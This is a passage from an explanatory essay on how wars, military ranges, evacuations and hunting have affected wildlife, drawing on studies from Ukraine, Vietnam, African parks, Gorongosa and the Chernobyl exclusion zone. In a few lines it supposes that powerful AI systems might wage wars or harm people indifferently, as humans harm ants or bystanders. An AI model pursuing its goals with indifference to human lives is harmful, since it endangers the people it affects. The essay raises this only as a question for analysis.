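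As the fighting intensified, the cameras detected fewer roe deer and more red deer. They recorded the fewest roe deer on the day after the Russians left, probably because Ukrainian forces were moving through to secure the area. Wild boar and raccoon dogs seemed to avoid settlements, while foxes and lynx turned up near them more often, perhaps to find food.

The study measured activity rather than deaths, so fewer pictures of roe deer may mean that they had died, had left, or were lying still in a thicket. More pictures of red deer may mean that the same deer were walking around more. Phelan's summary in *Changes in wildlife activity patterns in response to war in Ukraine* is that mammals reduced their activity, especially at night, which fits roe deer better than red deer. Two winters can also differ for reasons unrelated to war, although the daily scores help with that problem by comparing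 calmer and more violent days within the same year. The researchers say that the occupation was too short to establish long-term trends.

They know of no similar data from the rest of Ukraine, where the fighting has been much longer and heavier. *The environmental health impacts of Russia's war on Ukraine* reports that military activity has harmed about 30% of the country's protected areas, or more than 1.2 million hectares. That figure doesn't distinguish a reserve with a few trenches from one that has burned down. The article also says the war has brought the brown bear, lynx and barn owl to the verge of extinction. This can only be true of local populations, because all three species live across much of the world outside Ukraine.

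In EcoPolitic's *It's not just war and poachers*, WWF-Ukraine zoologist Igor Dykyi says that large animals and birds are fleeing the combat zone in great numbers, but that wildlife is increasing considerably elsewhere in Ukraine, partly because of a wartime ban on hunting.

### Rare species on firing ranges

Many military training ranges are unusually good places for wildlife, despite the explosions and noise. The US Department of Defense manages about 25 million acres, roughly 1% of the country, and more than 400 threatened or endangered species live there, around a quarter of those on the national list. The British Army trains on some 94,000 acres of Salisbury Plain in southern England, which include the largest remaining stretch of chalk grassland in northwestern Europe. Farmers plowed up or fertilized most of Britain's other chalk grassland during the twentieth century.

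Gunners tend to fire at the same target areas year after year, and much of a range is a safety margin that shells rarely hit. The army also keeps out farms and houses, which would have affected every acre. In a few cases the shelling helps wildlife. Saint Francis' satyr, a small brown butterfly, survives in the wild only at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, and some of its colonies are inside the artillery impact zones. Exploding shells start fires that stop trees from shading out the wet meadows the butterfly needs.

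The American figures make the benefit look somewhat larger than it is. Many bases are in Hawaii, California and Florida, which have many rare species anyway, and federal law requires the military to look after those on its land. A range is also much safer for animals than a battlefield, because the soldiers have food supplies and go home afterward. Even so, these places show that land can take regular bombardment for decades and still support more wildlife than nearby wheat fields.

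### Weapons compared with land use

Some of the harm in a war depends on how powerful the weapons are and how often people use them. Other harm depends on how much land people take over during and after the fighting and what they do there. In most of these cases, land use seems to have mattered more in the long run.

Even a very large conventional bomb destroys habitat over only a small part of a country. The "daisy cutter" that the United States used in Vietnam killed everything within 3,000 feet, an area of about one square mile, down to the earthworms. Covering South Vietnam would have taken tens of thousands of them. Rome plows, bulldozers used to clear forest, could clear one and a half square miles in a day. American planes dropped about 3.5 million tons of conventional bombs on Indochina, which by Biggs's figures is far more than all sides dropped in the Second World War, but most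 of the heavy bombing missions targeted the main supply routes.

The Mekong Delta was bombed comparatively little, but the United States brought in small engines as part of its economic aid, and by 1975 as many as a million were powering boats and irrigation pumps there. Farmers used them to expand into wetlands that had been too prone to flooding. In the highlands, communist forces built roads to keep supplies moving under the bombs. The farms and roads outlasted the war, and many veterans later settled along the roads.

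War can also protect habitat, as it did in parts of Colombia. Armed groups there cleared some forests for cattle and coca but made people leave others standing because the trees hid them. Daskin and Pringle report that after the 2016 peace agreement, fires inside protected areas that rebels had controlled increased by 600% between 2017 and 2018. With the shooting largely over, farmers and developers could move in.

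Daskin and Pringle cite a study that found that tropical forest disappeared two to four times as fast in places with armed conflict as in peaceful ones between 1992 and 2015. The study didn't adjust for population or for how easily people could reach the trees, so it can't show how much of the difference the conflicts caused. The number of people killed in a conflict doesn't predict how badly wildlife will fare.

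Herbicides and stored hazards are the main exceptions. Planes could spread herbicide over millions of acres. At Kakhovka, explosives in a single dam drained a reservoir slightly larger than Tenerife, because earlier generations had stored so much water behind it. Damage of that sort depends more on what people have built near the bomb than on the bomb's size.

If wars between AI powers followed the same pattern, human bystanders would often be in more danger from the mines, factories and bases that supported the fighting than from stray fire. But in the wars behind this pattern, nobody used weapons that could alter the climate of whole continents. Smoke from a large nuclear war might do that, and it would reach people and animals far from any land the combatants wanted.

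## Hunting, displaced people and the collapse of protection in wartime

In most of the wars that biologists have studied, large animals seem to have been in more danger from people who wanted to eat or sell them than from shells aimed at other targets. War leaves people hungry and well armed, and it drives off the rangers who would normally stop the hunting.

### Large mammals in Africa's parks, 1946 to 2010

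Until 2018, nobody had measured the overall effect of war on wildlife across a continent. Some case studies found that war harmed wildlife, while others found that it helped, because fighting sometimes kept hunters out. Daskin and Pringle went through about 500 articles and reports to find population estimates for large plant-eating mammals in African protected areas. For each population counted in at least two different years, they calculated how fast it had grown or shrunk between counts. They then used databases of armed conflicts to see how often fighting had occurred in that area over the same period.

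They expressed each trend as a yearly growth factor, where 1 means a stable population. A herd with a factor of 0.98 shrinks by 2% a year and halves in about 35 years.

According to Princeton University's *The ecological costs of war in Africa*, the study covered 253 populations of 36 species in 126 protected areas across 19 countries, so accounts that mention 253 populations and those that mention 36 species in 126 areas are both right. Elephants in two different parks count as two populations, and the average park contributed about two populations. The finding that 71% of protected areas saw conflict between 1946 and 2010 applies to the whole continent, including many parks without usable animal counts. About a quarter of Africa's protected areas went through nine or more years of war.

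In peaceful parks, the average population was almost exactly stable. One year of conflict every two to five decades was enough to push the average into decline, and in the parks with the most frequent conflict nearly every population was shrinking. How often a park saw conflict predicted its wildlife trends better than anything else the researchers tested, both over the full 65 years and for 1989 to 2010 alone. But few populations disappeared entirely, so most parks still had animals from which the herds could regrow.

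### Why the number of deaths made no difference

Daskin and Pringle also tested the effects of species' body mass, park size, drought, the presence of minerals, and several measures of development and governance, including corruption. None of these had a statistically significant effect over either period. Neither did the intensity of the conflict, which they measured by how many people died.

A minor insurgency seems to have been about as bad for antelope as a major war, which suggests that bullets and bombs were not the main cause of the declines. Daskin told Princeton University that most of the harm seems to come from social and economic disruption, which weakens a society's ability to fund or prioritize conservation. This disruption can stop rangers' salaries even in a war that kills few people.

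The result for minerals also fits this explanation. If armies had damaged parks mainly by mining gold or diamonds, wildlife should have done worse where there were deposits.

These conclusions are inferred from the absence of effects, which is weaker evidence than a direct measurement. Death tolls from remote wars are often unreliable, and errors in them could hide a real effect. The researchers could test intensity only for the later period, which had 172 population trends. Corruption scores did not predict wildlife declines, though one might expect them to if weak institutions are to blame. Perhaps a national score is a poor guide to whether a particular park can pay its rangers.

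Hugh Possingham, then chief scientist at the Nature Conservancy, suggested that even a small conflict may be a symptom of broader social problems, and that these are the main cause of the declines. If he is right, some of these parks would have lost animals even without a war.

### Hunger, rifles and missing rangers

Gaynor, Fiorella and colleagues (2016) had already reached a similar view in *War and wildlife*, using a different kind of evidence. They read 144 case studies from around the world and recorded every way each linked armed conflict to wildlife. They found 24 kinds of link, and the average case study mentioned about four. The table shows some of the most common.

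| What happened during the conflict | Case studies that mention it |
|---|---|
| Authorities became less able to enforce conservation rules | 67 |
| Displaced people gathered wood and other natural resources | 42 |
| People avoided the conflict area, which helped wildlife | 35 |
| Displaced people killed wildlife for food | 34 |
| Mines, bombs or chemicals killed wildlife | 30 |
| Guns became easier to get | 29 |
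| Combatants ate wildlife | 27 |
| Armies damaged the environment as a tactic | 23 |
| Valuable wildlife products helped pay for the war | 19 |

Of the case studies, 94% described harmful effects on wildlife and 33% described helpful ones. These percentages reflect what researchers noticed, not how many animals died. Gaynor and colleagues included explanations based on anecdotes, and few of the case studies had tested cause and effect.

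In the Middle East, by contrast, weapons ranked first. Half of the Middle Eastern cases were wars between states, which tended to be shorter and more destructive to the environment, while many of the African and Latin American cases were civil wars that lasted decades. The finding that hunger and lawlessness matter more than weapons may therefore apply mainly to long civil wars, and less to wars between well-supplied armies.

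Large herbivores are an obvious target when food runs short. Daskin told Princeton Alumni Weekly that they are "essentially walking stores of meat". In the mid-2000s, rebels killed hundreds of hippos around Virunga National Park in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

Nobody kept regular wildlife counts during Angola's civil war of 1975 to 2002. For *Warfare-induced mammal population declines in Southwestern Africa* (2020), Braga-Pereira, Peres and colleagues therefore asked 115 experienced hunters around Quiçama National Park to rate from memory, on a scale from 0 to 4, how common each species had been before, during and after the war. By the hunters' account, 20 of 26 species became scarcer during the war.

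All of them mentioned the spread of automatic rifles, which the warring parties had handed out so that people could fight rival militias. About 70% said the money for anti-poaching patrols had stopped, and almost as many mentioned the military bases inside the protected area. Rifles let hunters kill from far away, so animals on the open savanna fared worse than those in the forest. Hunters killed large animals first and moved on to smaller ones as the large ones ran out. Quiçama once had about 8,000 red buffalo, but only small groups survive, in patches of forest.

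Hunting increased whenever there was a ceasefire. Hunters stayed out longer and covered more ground because they were less likely to run into guerrillas. The fighting had apparently limited hunting, even though the war also supplied the rifles and removed the patrols.

Some of these hunters were recalling animal numbers from forty years earlier, so their ratings can't support exact percentages, but they are better evidence of which species became rare. The largest species declined most. Daskin and Pringle found that body mass made no difference, but they studied only large herbivores, all of them worth hunting, while the Angolan list ranged from elephants to the talapoin, a monkey that weighs little more than a kilogram.

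During Nepal's civil war of 1996 to 2006, both the government and the Maoist rebels confiscated villagers' weapons, and Gaynor and colleagues report that animals in public forests are thought to have recovered as a result. But poachers killed more of the country's rhinos and tigers as enforcement of conservation laws weakened.

Armed groups also killed elephants for money. According to reports in the 1980s, up to 100,000 had died in rebel-held parts of Angola. Braga-Pereira and colleagues think the parties to the war probably exchanged ivory from Quiçama for automatic weapons. Soldiers were often poachers. In *Wildlife declines where wars rage*, Daskin recalls a wildlife technician who helped reopen a Mozambican park in 1994 and had to confiscate AK-47s from soldiers hunting there.

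Rangers who stay at their posts may be in great danger. More than 150 have died on the job in eastern Congo since 1980. Attacks forced guards out of the Okapi Reserve, also in Congo, and they could no longer stop people from killing elephants.

It can be hard to establish afterward how far protection broke down. The last wild population of northern white rhinos lived in Congo's Garamba National Park. Daskin and Pringle write that it died out after anti-poaching work collapsed during the wars of the 1990s. Gaynor and colleagues cite an assessment of the same park that unexpectedly found patrols had continued throughout the conflict. Both accounts could be true if the patrols went out but were too weak to stop well-armed poachers. In 2022 only two northern white rhinos were left, both females living in captivity in Kenya.

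### Gorongosa before and after the war

Comparisons between parks can mislead, because the peaceful ones may have been better run to begin with. Counts from the same park before and after a war avoid that problem, and Gorongosa National Park in central Mozambique has them. *War-induced collapse and asymmetric recovery of large-mammal populations in Gorongosa National Park* (Stalmans, Massad and colleagues, 2019) compares aerial surveys from around 1970 with surveys from 1994 to 2018. Before the war, nine species of large herbivores in the heart of the park together weighed about 9,300 kilograms per square kilometer, comparable to the Serengeti.

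The civil war lasted from 1977 to 1992, and much of the fighting was in and around the park. Militia based there hunted the large mammals mainly for meat, according to *Anthropogenically driven spatial niche partitioning in a large herbivore assemblage*. Ivory from the park also helped to finance the war. By the first surveys after the war, the combined weight of the nine species had fallen by 96%. Elephants, hippos and zebras had declined by 93 to 97%, and buffalo and wildebeest by more than 99%. The park had about 6,000 buffalo in 1972, and National Geographic reports that surveys at the end of the war found 15.

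The exact percentages are uncertain because the first flights covered only a small part of the park. A survey in 2000 happened to pass over most of the elephants and produced an improbably high estimate, while a survey two years later found none. Stalmans and colleagues are still confident about the scale of the collapse, which people who knew the park before the war also described.

Gorongosa's predators also declined, although people rarely hunt carnivores for food. They lost their prey, and some died in snares set for other animals. Predators are much rarer than their prey because 1,000 kilograms of prey can generally support only about 15 kilograms of carnivores. The park had about 200 lions before the war, and *The Primates of Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique* describes only a handful left after it. Leopards, hyenas and wild dogs had almost disappeared. With so few large herbivores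 eating young trees, woodland spread over more of the park.

By 2018, the nine herbivore species had regained about 95% of their combined prewar weight, but the mix of animals was very different. Waterbuck, a kind of antelope, had risen from about 4% of the weight before the war to more than 74%, with over 55,000 animals. Elephants, hippos and buffalo together had fallen from almost nine-tenths to less than a quarter. Surveyors counted 13 zebras in the main survey area.

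Stalmans and colleagues can't fully explain the success of waterbuck, but they suspect that more of them survived the war. Waterbuck can live all year on the floodplain, which people can't reach for much of the year. Hunters crossing it are visible from far away, and it has hardly any trees to fix a snare to.

People helped the recovery, mostly by guarding the surviving animals. In 2004 an American foundation began working with the Mozambican government to restore the park. The project later brought in 465 animals of seven species, mainly buffalo and wildebeest. None belonged to the nine species that are now most numerous. In 2015 and 2016 alone, rangers confiscated 12,363 snares.

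Peace alone would probably not have been enough. In 2000, eight years after the war ended, observers flew 337 kilometers of survey lines north of the park, where there was no such protection. They saw only one animal from the nine species, a sable antelope.

Gorongosa National Park (2025) reported a record count of 110,513 large animals in the park in October 2024, including 2,748 crocodiles, and no signs of illegal hunting. Elephants are also increasing across Mozambique, from 9,114 in 2018 to an estimated 22,718 in the 2025 census, according to BIOFUND's *Mozambique Estimates 22,718 Elephants and Records Signs of Wildlife Recovery* (2026). That would be growth of about 14% a year, roughly twice as fast as elephants can normally breed, so better counting or elephants arriving from neighboring countries probably accounts for some of the increase.

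### Refugees and forests

People who flee a war need firewood, building poles and somewhere to grow food. In central Congo, displaced people moved into protected forests and cleared them at twice the peacetime rate. People escaping the Rwandan civil war and genocide cut down parts of Nyungwe National Park and much of the Gishwati forest reserve. The animals in those forests lived on land that people needed, like the animals that farmers displace in peacetime.

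It is less clear whether war speeds up forest loss in general. Daskin and Pringle's statement that tropical forest disappeared two to four times as fast in conflict areas is based on *Diverging forest land use dynamics induced by armed conflict across the tropics* (Landholm, Pradhan and Kropp, 2019). According to that study's summary, places with fighting across the tropics were four times as likely as average to lose forest in the following years, and those in Colombia were eight times as likely. Neither these figures nor the earlier one come with controls for population and access.

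Christiansen, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Causal Inference for Spatio-Temporal Data*, showed how much such controls can matter. They divided Colombia into squares ten kilometers wide and looked at each year from 2000 to 2018. Squares with conflict lost almost 50% more forest than squares without it. But conflict and forest loss were both concentrated near roads, so conflict could appear to cause forest loss even if it didn't.

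To deal with this, the researchers in effect compared each square with itself in years with and without conflict. This removes the effect of anything about the square that stays the same, including things nobody has measured. In this comparison, conflict was associated with slightly less forest loss on average, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Conflict seemed to increase forest loss in some regions and reduce it in others.

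This method can't correct for things that change over time, such as cattle prices. It could also miss the harm when refugees leave one square and cut down trees in another. Still, the evidence that war increases deforestation is much weaker than the evidence that it reduces large mammal populations. *The impacts of warfare and armed conflict on land systems*, a review based on a global conflict dataset, concludes that war can greatly change land use, but not in a consistent direction.

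### Gaps in the record

*Mammal and bird species ranges overlap with armed conflicts* (Mendiratta, Osuri and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest attempt to study war and wildlife worldwide. It overlays maps of armed conflict from 1989 to 2018 on maps of where species live. At least 78% of land mammal species and 85% of bird species had some conflict within their range.

Those percentages are less alarming than they sound, because a bird that lives all over Africa counts even if the only fighting was in one corner of one country. For about 225 mammals and 390 birds, conflict affected at least half of the range and lasted 15 years or more, according to WCS's *Armed Conflicts a Threat to Wildlife*. Threatened species whose ranges overlapped with conflict were more likely to be declining than other threatened species, and hunting and habitat loss were more prominent among the threats to them. Maps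 alone can't show that the wars caused these differences, since poor tropical countries tend to have more wars and more hunting.

The IUCN's list of threatened species gives a far lower figure. In 2021 CTV News reported that the list named war, civil unrest or military exercises as a threat to 219 species, out of more than 30,000 at risk. The count is probably too low, because an assessor who lists hunting as the threat to an antelope may not add that the hunters got their rifles from a civil war.

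Most information about African wildlife comes from a few countries. Daskin and Pringle looked at the Living Planet Index, a widely used database of animal populations, and found that 81% of its data on Africa's large herbivores, carnivores and primates came from South Africa, Tanzania, Kenya, Zimbabwe and Uganda. Biologists have repeatedly counted the animals in South Africa's Kruger National Park, while much of the Congo Basin has few or no reliable counts.

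It is hard to know which way this distorts the picture. A park that lost all its wildlife may have had no earlier count for comparison, which would make total losses look rarer than they were. But wildlife may also have flourished in some war zones where no biologist was present to record it.

There is also hardly any research on how war affects invertebrates. Of the 115 case studies in Gaynor and colleagues' review that looked at animals rather than habitat alone, about 1% dealt with invertebrates.

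### Use and indifference

Hawking's engineer kills the ants because of where they live. A soldier who shoots a buffalo for dinner may be just as indifferent to the animal's welfare, but he kills it because it is useful to him. The slaughter at Gorongosa is therefore poor evidence for the ant comparison, unless an AI power would also want something from human bodies or labor.

Some animals were in danger because people valued them alive. Rebels advancing through Virunga National Park in 2007 warned that they would kill its gorillas if the Congolese authorities fought back, a threat that could work only because other people cared about the gorillas. Charcoal producers under militia control did kill mountain gorillas there, in an attempt to bring down the park.

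War can also turn an animal that people mostly ignored into a threat. When automatic rifles spread through Balochistan, Pakistan, during the Soviet-Afghan War, wild sheep and goats declined sharply. The snow leopards that had preyed on them began to take livestock, and herders killed the leopards until none were left in the area.

Other wartime losses fit the ant comparison much better. Nobody wanted anything from the elephants that stepped on landmines in southern Angola, where at least 30 died, or from the birds in a forest that refugees cut down for firewood. These deaths are harder to count than deaths from hunting, and the case studies suggest that they make up a smaller share of large mammal deaths.

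Quiçama offers a rough test of how animals fare in a war when people have no use for them. Hunters there seldom killed species weighing less than about 12 kilograms, and they remembered little or no change in the numbers of most of these species over 27 years of war. Small animals also breed faster than elephants and buffalo, so being hunted less may explain only part of why they fared better.

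## The Chernobyl exclusion zone after people left

People left the area around Chernobyl, whereas those in Quiçama stayed but had little use for the smaller animals. On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine, and in the following weeks the authorities moved people and farm animals out of about 3,500 square kilometers. They later enlarged the area to 4,760 square kilometers, according to Beresford, Scott and Copplestone, in *Field effects studies in the Chernobyl Exclusion Zone*. The exclusion zone now lies partly in Ukraine and partly in Belarus.

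The evacuation was a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions much as a researcher might on purpose. Most farming, logging and hunting stopped across an area larger than Rhode Island, but the accident also left radioactive cesium and strontium in the soil. Whether animal populations grew or shrank depended on whether the absence of people helped them more than the radiation harmed them.

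Researchers agree that the radiation did severe damage at first. It killed the pines near the reactor, in what people now call the Red Forest, and probably killed many small mammals. Three to seven kilometers from the plant, the number of soil invertebrates fell about tenfold. Researchers disagree about the radiation's effects in later decades, after many of the shorter-lived radioactive substances had decayed.

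### Tracks in the snow

Deryabina, Kuchmel and colleagues (2015), in *Long-term census data reveal abundant wildlife populations at Chernobyl*, tested whether radiation was still keeping large mammals scarce on the Belarusian side, a reserve that makes up about half the zone. If it was, the most contaminated areas should have had the fewest animals. Surveyors counted tracks in the snow along 35 routes between 2008 and 2010. After allowing for differences in habitat, the researchers found no sign that moose, wolves, wild boar, roe deer or foxes were scarcer where there was more radioactive cesium.

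They also compared the whole reserve with four uncontaminated ones in Belarus. The Wildlife Society's *TWS member finds mammals in Chernobyl recovering* lists these as Berezinsky, Braslaw Lakes, Belovezh and Narochansky. Moose, red deer, roe deer and boar were about as common near Chernobyl as in the other reserves, and wolves were more than seven times as common. Estimates based on tracks are rough, but surveyors used the same method everywhere, so the comparison is more reliable than any single estimate. A comparison with a Russian reserve 250 kilometers away gave more mixed results. Wolf tracks were 19 times as frequent at Chernobyl, but roe deer tracks were only a quarter as frequent.

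Helicopter counts of moose, roe deer and boar all rose over the first ten years after the accident, but boar numbers dropped in 1993 and 1994, during an outbreak of swine fever and after wolves had multiplied. Elsewhere in the former Soviet Union, moose and boar declined rapidly in the early 1990s as rural poverty grew and wildlife management weakened. That decline resembles the wartime declines in African parks, but few people were left in the exclusion zone to hunt.

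The main gap in this evidence is the lack of a count from before the accident. Jim Smith, one of the researchers, said they were "pretty confident" that the zone had held fewer animals then, according to Popular Science's *The Evacuated Chernobyl Is Now Teeming With Wildlife*. That judgment is probably right, since people had hunted, logged and farmed there. The helicopter counts began only in 1987, after the worst of the radiation, so part of the rise may have been a recovery from deaths the accident caused. Twenty years later, animal numbers in the zone were similar to those in uncontaminated reserves, which is better evidence that the contamination was not holding them down.

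Gizmodo's headline, *Chernobyl's Wolf Population Is Now 7 Times Higher Than Before the Disaster*, overlooks the missing baseline and presents a comparison between places as a comparison between dates. Beresford and Wood raised a different reservation about the 2015 study in *Chernobyl Wildlife Make a Comeback Despite Contamination*. They wrote that surveys at other times of year might give slightly different results, but still called the study the best evaluation available at the time.

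### Cameras across northern Ukraine

The Belarusian study compared the zone only with other reserves. Kudrenko and colleagues also compared it with unprotected land, using cameras at 174 sites in Polissia, a lowland region covering about 60,000 square kilometers of northern Ukraine. They put 87 cameras in the Ukrainian part of the zone, 68 in six other protected areas, and 19 on unprotected land next to some of those areas. The cameras ran in 2020 and 2021, before the Russian occupation, and photographed people at 3 of the 87 sites in the zone and 57 of the 87 elsewhere.

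The cameras recorded 13 species of wild land mammal, and the zone was the only area where they recorded all 13. This is partly because it had half the cameras. The Cheremskyi reserve, where only roe deer were recorded, had just one camera.

A camera that never photographs a lynx doesn't prove that lynx never visit the site. The researchers therefore estimated occupancy, which is the probability that a species uses a given site, corrected for the chance that the camera misses it. They treated each day as a separate attempt to photograph the animal. If ψ is the occupancy and p is the chance of a photograph on any one day at a site the species uses, then the chance that a camera still has no photographs after n days is

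(1 − ψ) + ψ(1 − p)^n

The first term covers sites the species doesn't use, and the second covers sites it uses but where the camera missed it every day. If a camera at a site used by lynx has a 2% chance of photographing one each day, the chance that it photographs none in 60 days is 0.98^60, or about 30%. If 35 out of 100 such cameras photographed lynx, the best estimate would be that lynx used about 50 of the sites. The daily chance is estimated from how often the species reappears at sites where it has already been photographed. In the full model, both the probability that a site is used (ψ) and the daily chance of detection (p) can vary with things like forest cover, roads and the presence of people.

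The table compares the photographs of three carnivores with the occupancy estimates.

| Species | Sites with photographs in the zone (of 87) | Sites with photographs elsewhere (of 87) | Occupancy in the zone | Lowest occupancy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx | 8 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Wolf | 17 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Red fox | 23 | 12 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

The lynx result is the most dramatic, with an estimate of 0.74 in the zone and a low of 0.19 in the Rivne and Cheremskyi reserves combined. But cameras photographed lynx at only 8 sites in the zone, so the 0.74 depends mostly on the model's inference that lynx were present at many other sites where they were not photographed. Cameras photographed foxes at almost three times as many sites in the zone, yet the estimate for foxes was much lower. The photographs support the conclusion that lynx were more widespread in the zone than outside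 it, but they give little reason to trust the exact numbers.

Unprotected land had about the same mix of species as the small reserves nearby, and similar occupancy. The researchers take this as a sign that the small reserves aren't working well. Animals may also move across the boundaries, since all the cameras on unprotected land were close to a protected area and none were in the middle of the region's large farms.

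An area's formal category, such as nature reserve or national park, had no clear effect on occupancy, but red deer, foxes and raccoon dogs occupied more sites where more of the surrounding land was protected. In Good Morning America's *Large mammals thriving in Chernobyl exclusion zone*, Svitlana Kudrenko attributes the mammals' success to enforced restrictions on people across one large, continuous area. That seems plausible, but the zone is the largest of these areas and also has the fewest people, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributed. The neighboring Drevlianskyi reserve also had plenty of wildlife, though people appeared at 13 of its 17 sites. Some of its animals may come from the zone.

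Roads in the exclusion zone affected mammals less than the researchers expected. Mammals were no less likely to live in areas with more roads, and cameras close to a road were more likely to record wolves, lynx, boar and wild horses. Carnivores elsewhere also use quiet roads to hunt and travel. This suggests that much of the harm from a road comes from the vehicles and hunters on it.

The timing of the study is another weakness. The cameras ran in most of the zone in 2020 and everywhere else in 2021, so a difference between years could be mistaken for a difference between places. The model adjusted for the year, but only the western part of the zone had cameras in 2021. Large forest fires had also burned in the zone in spring 2020, and red deer and wild horses turned up more often in burned forest, perhaps because of the new growth there.

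Nearly a fifth of the study's about 31,200 photographs show people, livestock or dogs rather than wildlife. Red deer in the zone account for more than 11,000 of the rest, and the same deer can appear many times.

### Two different results for wolves

The two studies' results for wolves seem to conflict. In Belarus, wolves were more than seven times as common in the zone as in the other reserves. In Ukraine, wolf occupancy was 0.63 in the zone and 0.57 in Prypiat-Stokhid, the national park with the lowest figure.

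Part of the explanation is that the studies measured different things. The Belarusian figure is for density, the number of wolves in a given area. Occupancy measures only whether wolves use a site, so a site counts the same if one wolf passes by once or a large pack comes every week. Wolves also travel long distances. Love, Lance and colleagues (2026), in *Signatures of Radiation-Induced Stress and Putative Selection on Immune Targets*, tracked eight wolves in the zone and found that their home ranges averaged 255 square kilometers. That is about 26 squares of the grid the camera researchers used to place their cameras, so a few packs could occupy most of a park.

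This can't be the whole explanation. If wolves moved independently and at random, having seven times as many would raise an occupancy of 0.57 to above 0.99. Living in packs lowers the expected figure, because seven wolves traveling together visit no more sites than one. But the estimate of 0.57 is doubtful, because no camera in Prypiat-Stokhid photographed a wolf. Outside the zone and Drevlianskyi, wolves appeared at 1 of 70 sites.

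With so little data, the model can barely distinguish a park where wolves avoid the cameras from a park without wolves. Before it uses any photographs, its basic version treats every occupancy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, for an average of 0.5, which is already close to the estimate of 0.57. The photographs themselves fit the Belarusian result better, since wolves appeared at about a fifth of the sites in the zone.

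The studies were also done in different countries about a decade apart, and one relied on winter tracks while the other ran in summer and fall. Wolves may well be several times as common in the zone as in most of the surrounding region, but the sevenfold figure comes from a single dataset.

If wolves did benefit that much, it was probably because people in the zone had mostly stopped killing them. After the Second World War, the authorities in the region treated wolves as vermin and sponsored campaigns that killed thousands. *Walking on the dark side* (Kudrenko, Fenchuk and colleagues, 2023) reports that hunters in Belarus and Ukraine still shoot wolves all year round, and that poaching may limit their numbers even in protected areas. A better food supply is a less likely explanation, because moose, deer and boar were about as common in the other Belarusian reserves. According to the University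 of Georgia, James Beasley, who worked on the Belarusian study, also listed persecution among the pressures that wildlife had escaped, along with habitat loss and fragmentation.

People had hunted moose and boar for meat but had tried to get rid of wolves. Wolves did far better in the zone than moose and boar did, when each species is compared with its numbers in the other reserves.

### The dispute over radiation

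*Towards solving a scientific controversy* (2022) describes considerable disagreement among scientists about how radiation has affected wildlife at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Much of the argument about large mammals at Chernobyl concerns one set of footprints.

In February 2009, the biologists Anders Pape Møller and Timothy Mousseau surveyed tracks in the snow along 161 lines, each 100 meters long, in and near the Ukrainian part of the zone. They concluded that fewer mammals lived where radiation was higher. Deryabina and colleagues objected that the lines totaled only 16.1 kilometers and that the pair had surveyed each one only once. Their own routes were about 20 times as long in total, and surveyors had repeated the counts in two or three different years.

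Møller and Mousseau had measured radiation with a handheld meter, which can't account for the radioactive material an animal eats. They later joined a team that reanalyzed the same footprint data with better estimates of exposure. In *Dose reconstruction supports the interpretation of decreased abundance of mammals*, Beaugelin-Seiller, Garnier-Laplace and colleagues (2020) used soil measurements and each species' diet, size and home range to estimate how much radiation an animal would absorb per hour. They multiplied this dose by the length of a generation to get a total, then averaged the totals for 12 species at each location.

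On the 145 survey lines left after dropping 16 that belonged to a different survey plan, ten times the dose went with about 60% fewer mammals (uncertainty range 47% to 68%). The effect compounds, so a hundred times the dose would go with about 83% fewer. The estimated doses were also high enough in places that they might be expected to reduce breeding success, which makes the result more believable.

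However, this analysis improved only the dose estimates. It used the same footprints, and most of the lines had tracks from fewer than four animals. The team called its findings fragile and said that reconstructing the dose was not enough to prove that radiation had caused the difference.

Conditions near the reactor differ in other ways. Beresford and colleagues point out that a few extremely radioactive spots, most likely in the Red Forest, seem to have strongly influenced the original result. Birch, alder and undergrowth replaced the pines that died there, and the area remains poor habitat for many animals. It is also close to the power plant, where people still work. Animals might avoid it because of the radiation, the vegetation or the workers. Beaugelin-Seiller and colleagues considered industry and farming and found no significant effect, but they acknowledged that human activity was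 hard to measure.

Studies using cameras have found no such pattern. One from 2016 used 94 scented stations to attract animals and found no discernible effect of radiation on where boar and several carnivores lived, according to Mongabay's *Long-term wildlife impacts at Chornobyl, Fukushima may yield a new ecology* (2023). Beresford, Gashchak and colleagues (2023), in *Mammals in the Chornobyl Exclusion Zone's Red Forest*, put cameras in the Red Forest itself. They found that the radiation dose at a camera did not affect the number of species recorded there or how often hares, moose, red deer or roe deer triggered it.

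Smith, the Belarusian study's co-author, says the footprint survey and the later analysis have serious statistical flaws, and that much more robust studies contradict them. One of those studies is his own, so he has a stake. Still, the larger, repeated surveys and the cameras seem to be better evidence about large mammals than a single count over a few days. They can't rule out a small effect of radiation on numbers, and Smith accepts that extreme doses in the first weeks could have seriously affected animals in some places.

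The evidence on invertebrates is less clear. Møller and Mousseau also reported fewer butterflies, bumblebees and spiders at more radioactive sites, even at radiation levels similar to the natural background in Britain. An effect at such low levels would be surprising, but large mammals could be doing well even if some invertebrates aren't.

A population can also do well while radiation harms some of its members. Love and colleagues fitted wolves with collars that measured radiation, and compared them with wolves from a cleaner part of northern Belarus. The average lifetime dose was about 250 times as high in the zone. Blood samples from nine of the zone's wolves suggested that they had a smaller share of T and B immune cells, a shift that doctors also see in cancer patients after radiation treatment.

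The researchers then looked for genetic differences, adding two more wolves from the zone. They found 17 small variations in DNA that stood out in these animals, some in or near genes that affect immunity and the body's response to tumors. This may mean that wolves with certain genes are surviving better there. But the evidence for natural selection is tentative because it rests on 11 wolves from the zone and 9 from northern Belarus, and the researchers didn't test whether any of these genes protects a wolf from cancer. Infections or other differences between the two areas could also explain some of the changes in the blood. The researchers didn't count the wolves again, but took the figure of seven times the density from the 2015 study.

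The wolves' average radiation dose was roughly 50 times the recommended limit for the general public. People would not accept that dose, partly because they live for decades and a cancer may take many years to develop. A wolf there lives seven or eight years at most. Wolf counts therefore don't show that people could live safely in the zone.

### Horses and bison

Some of the zone's best-known animals are there because people brought them. In 1998 and 1999, conservationists released 23 Przewalski's horses on the Ukrainian side. The population grew by about 8% a year, to around 120 by 2021. The horses have spread into Belarus, where people reintroduced European bison in the 1990s.

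The camera study recorded 13 species in the zone, including the horses. The horses have clearly done well with few people around, but they are there only because people introduced them. Lynx returned on their own, as did the brown bears that appeared at two of the camera sites.

Fear of radiation probably does much to keep people away, but the zone's recovery also depends on governments that keep them out. Belarus turned its side into a reserve in 1988, and Ukraine did the same with most of its side in 2016. Guards limit who can enter.

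### Absence and indifference

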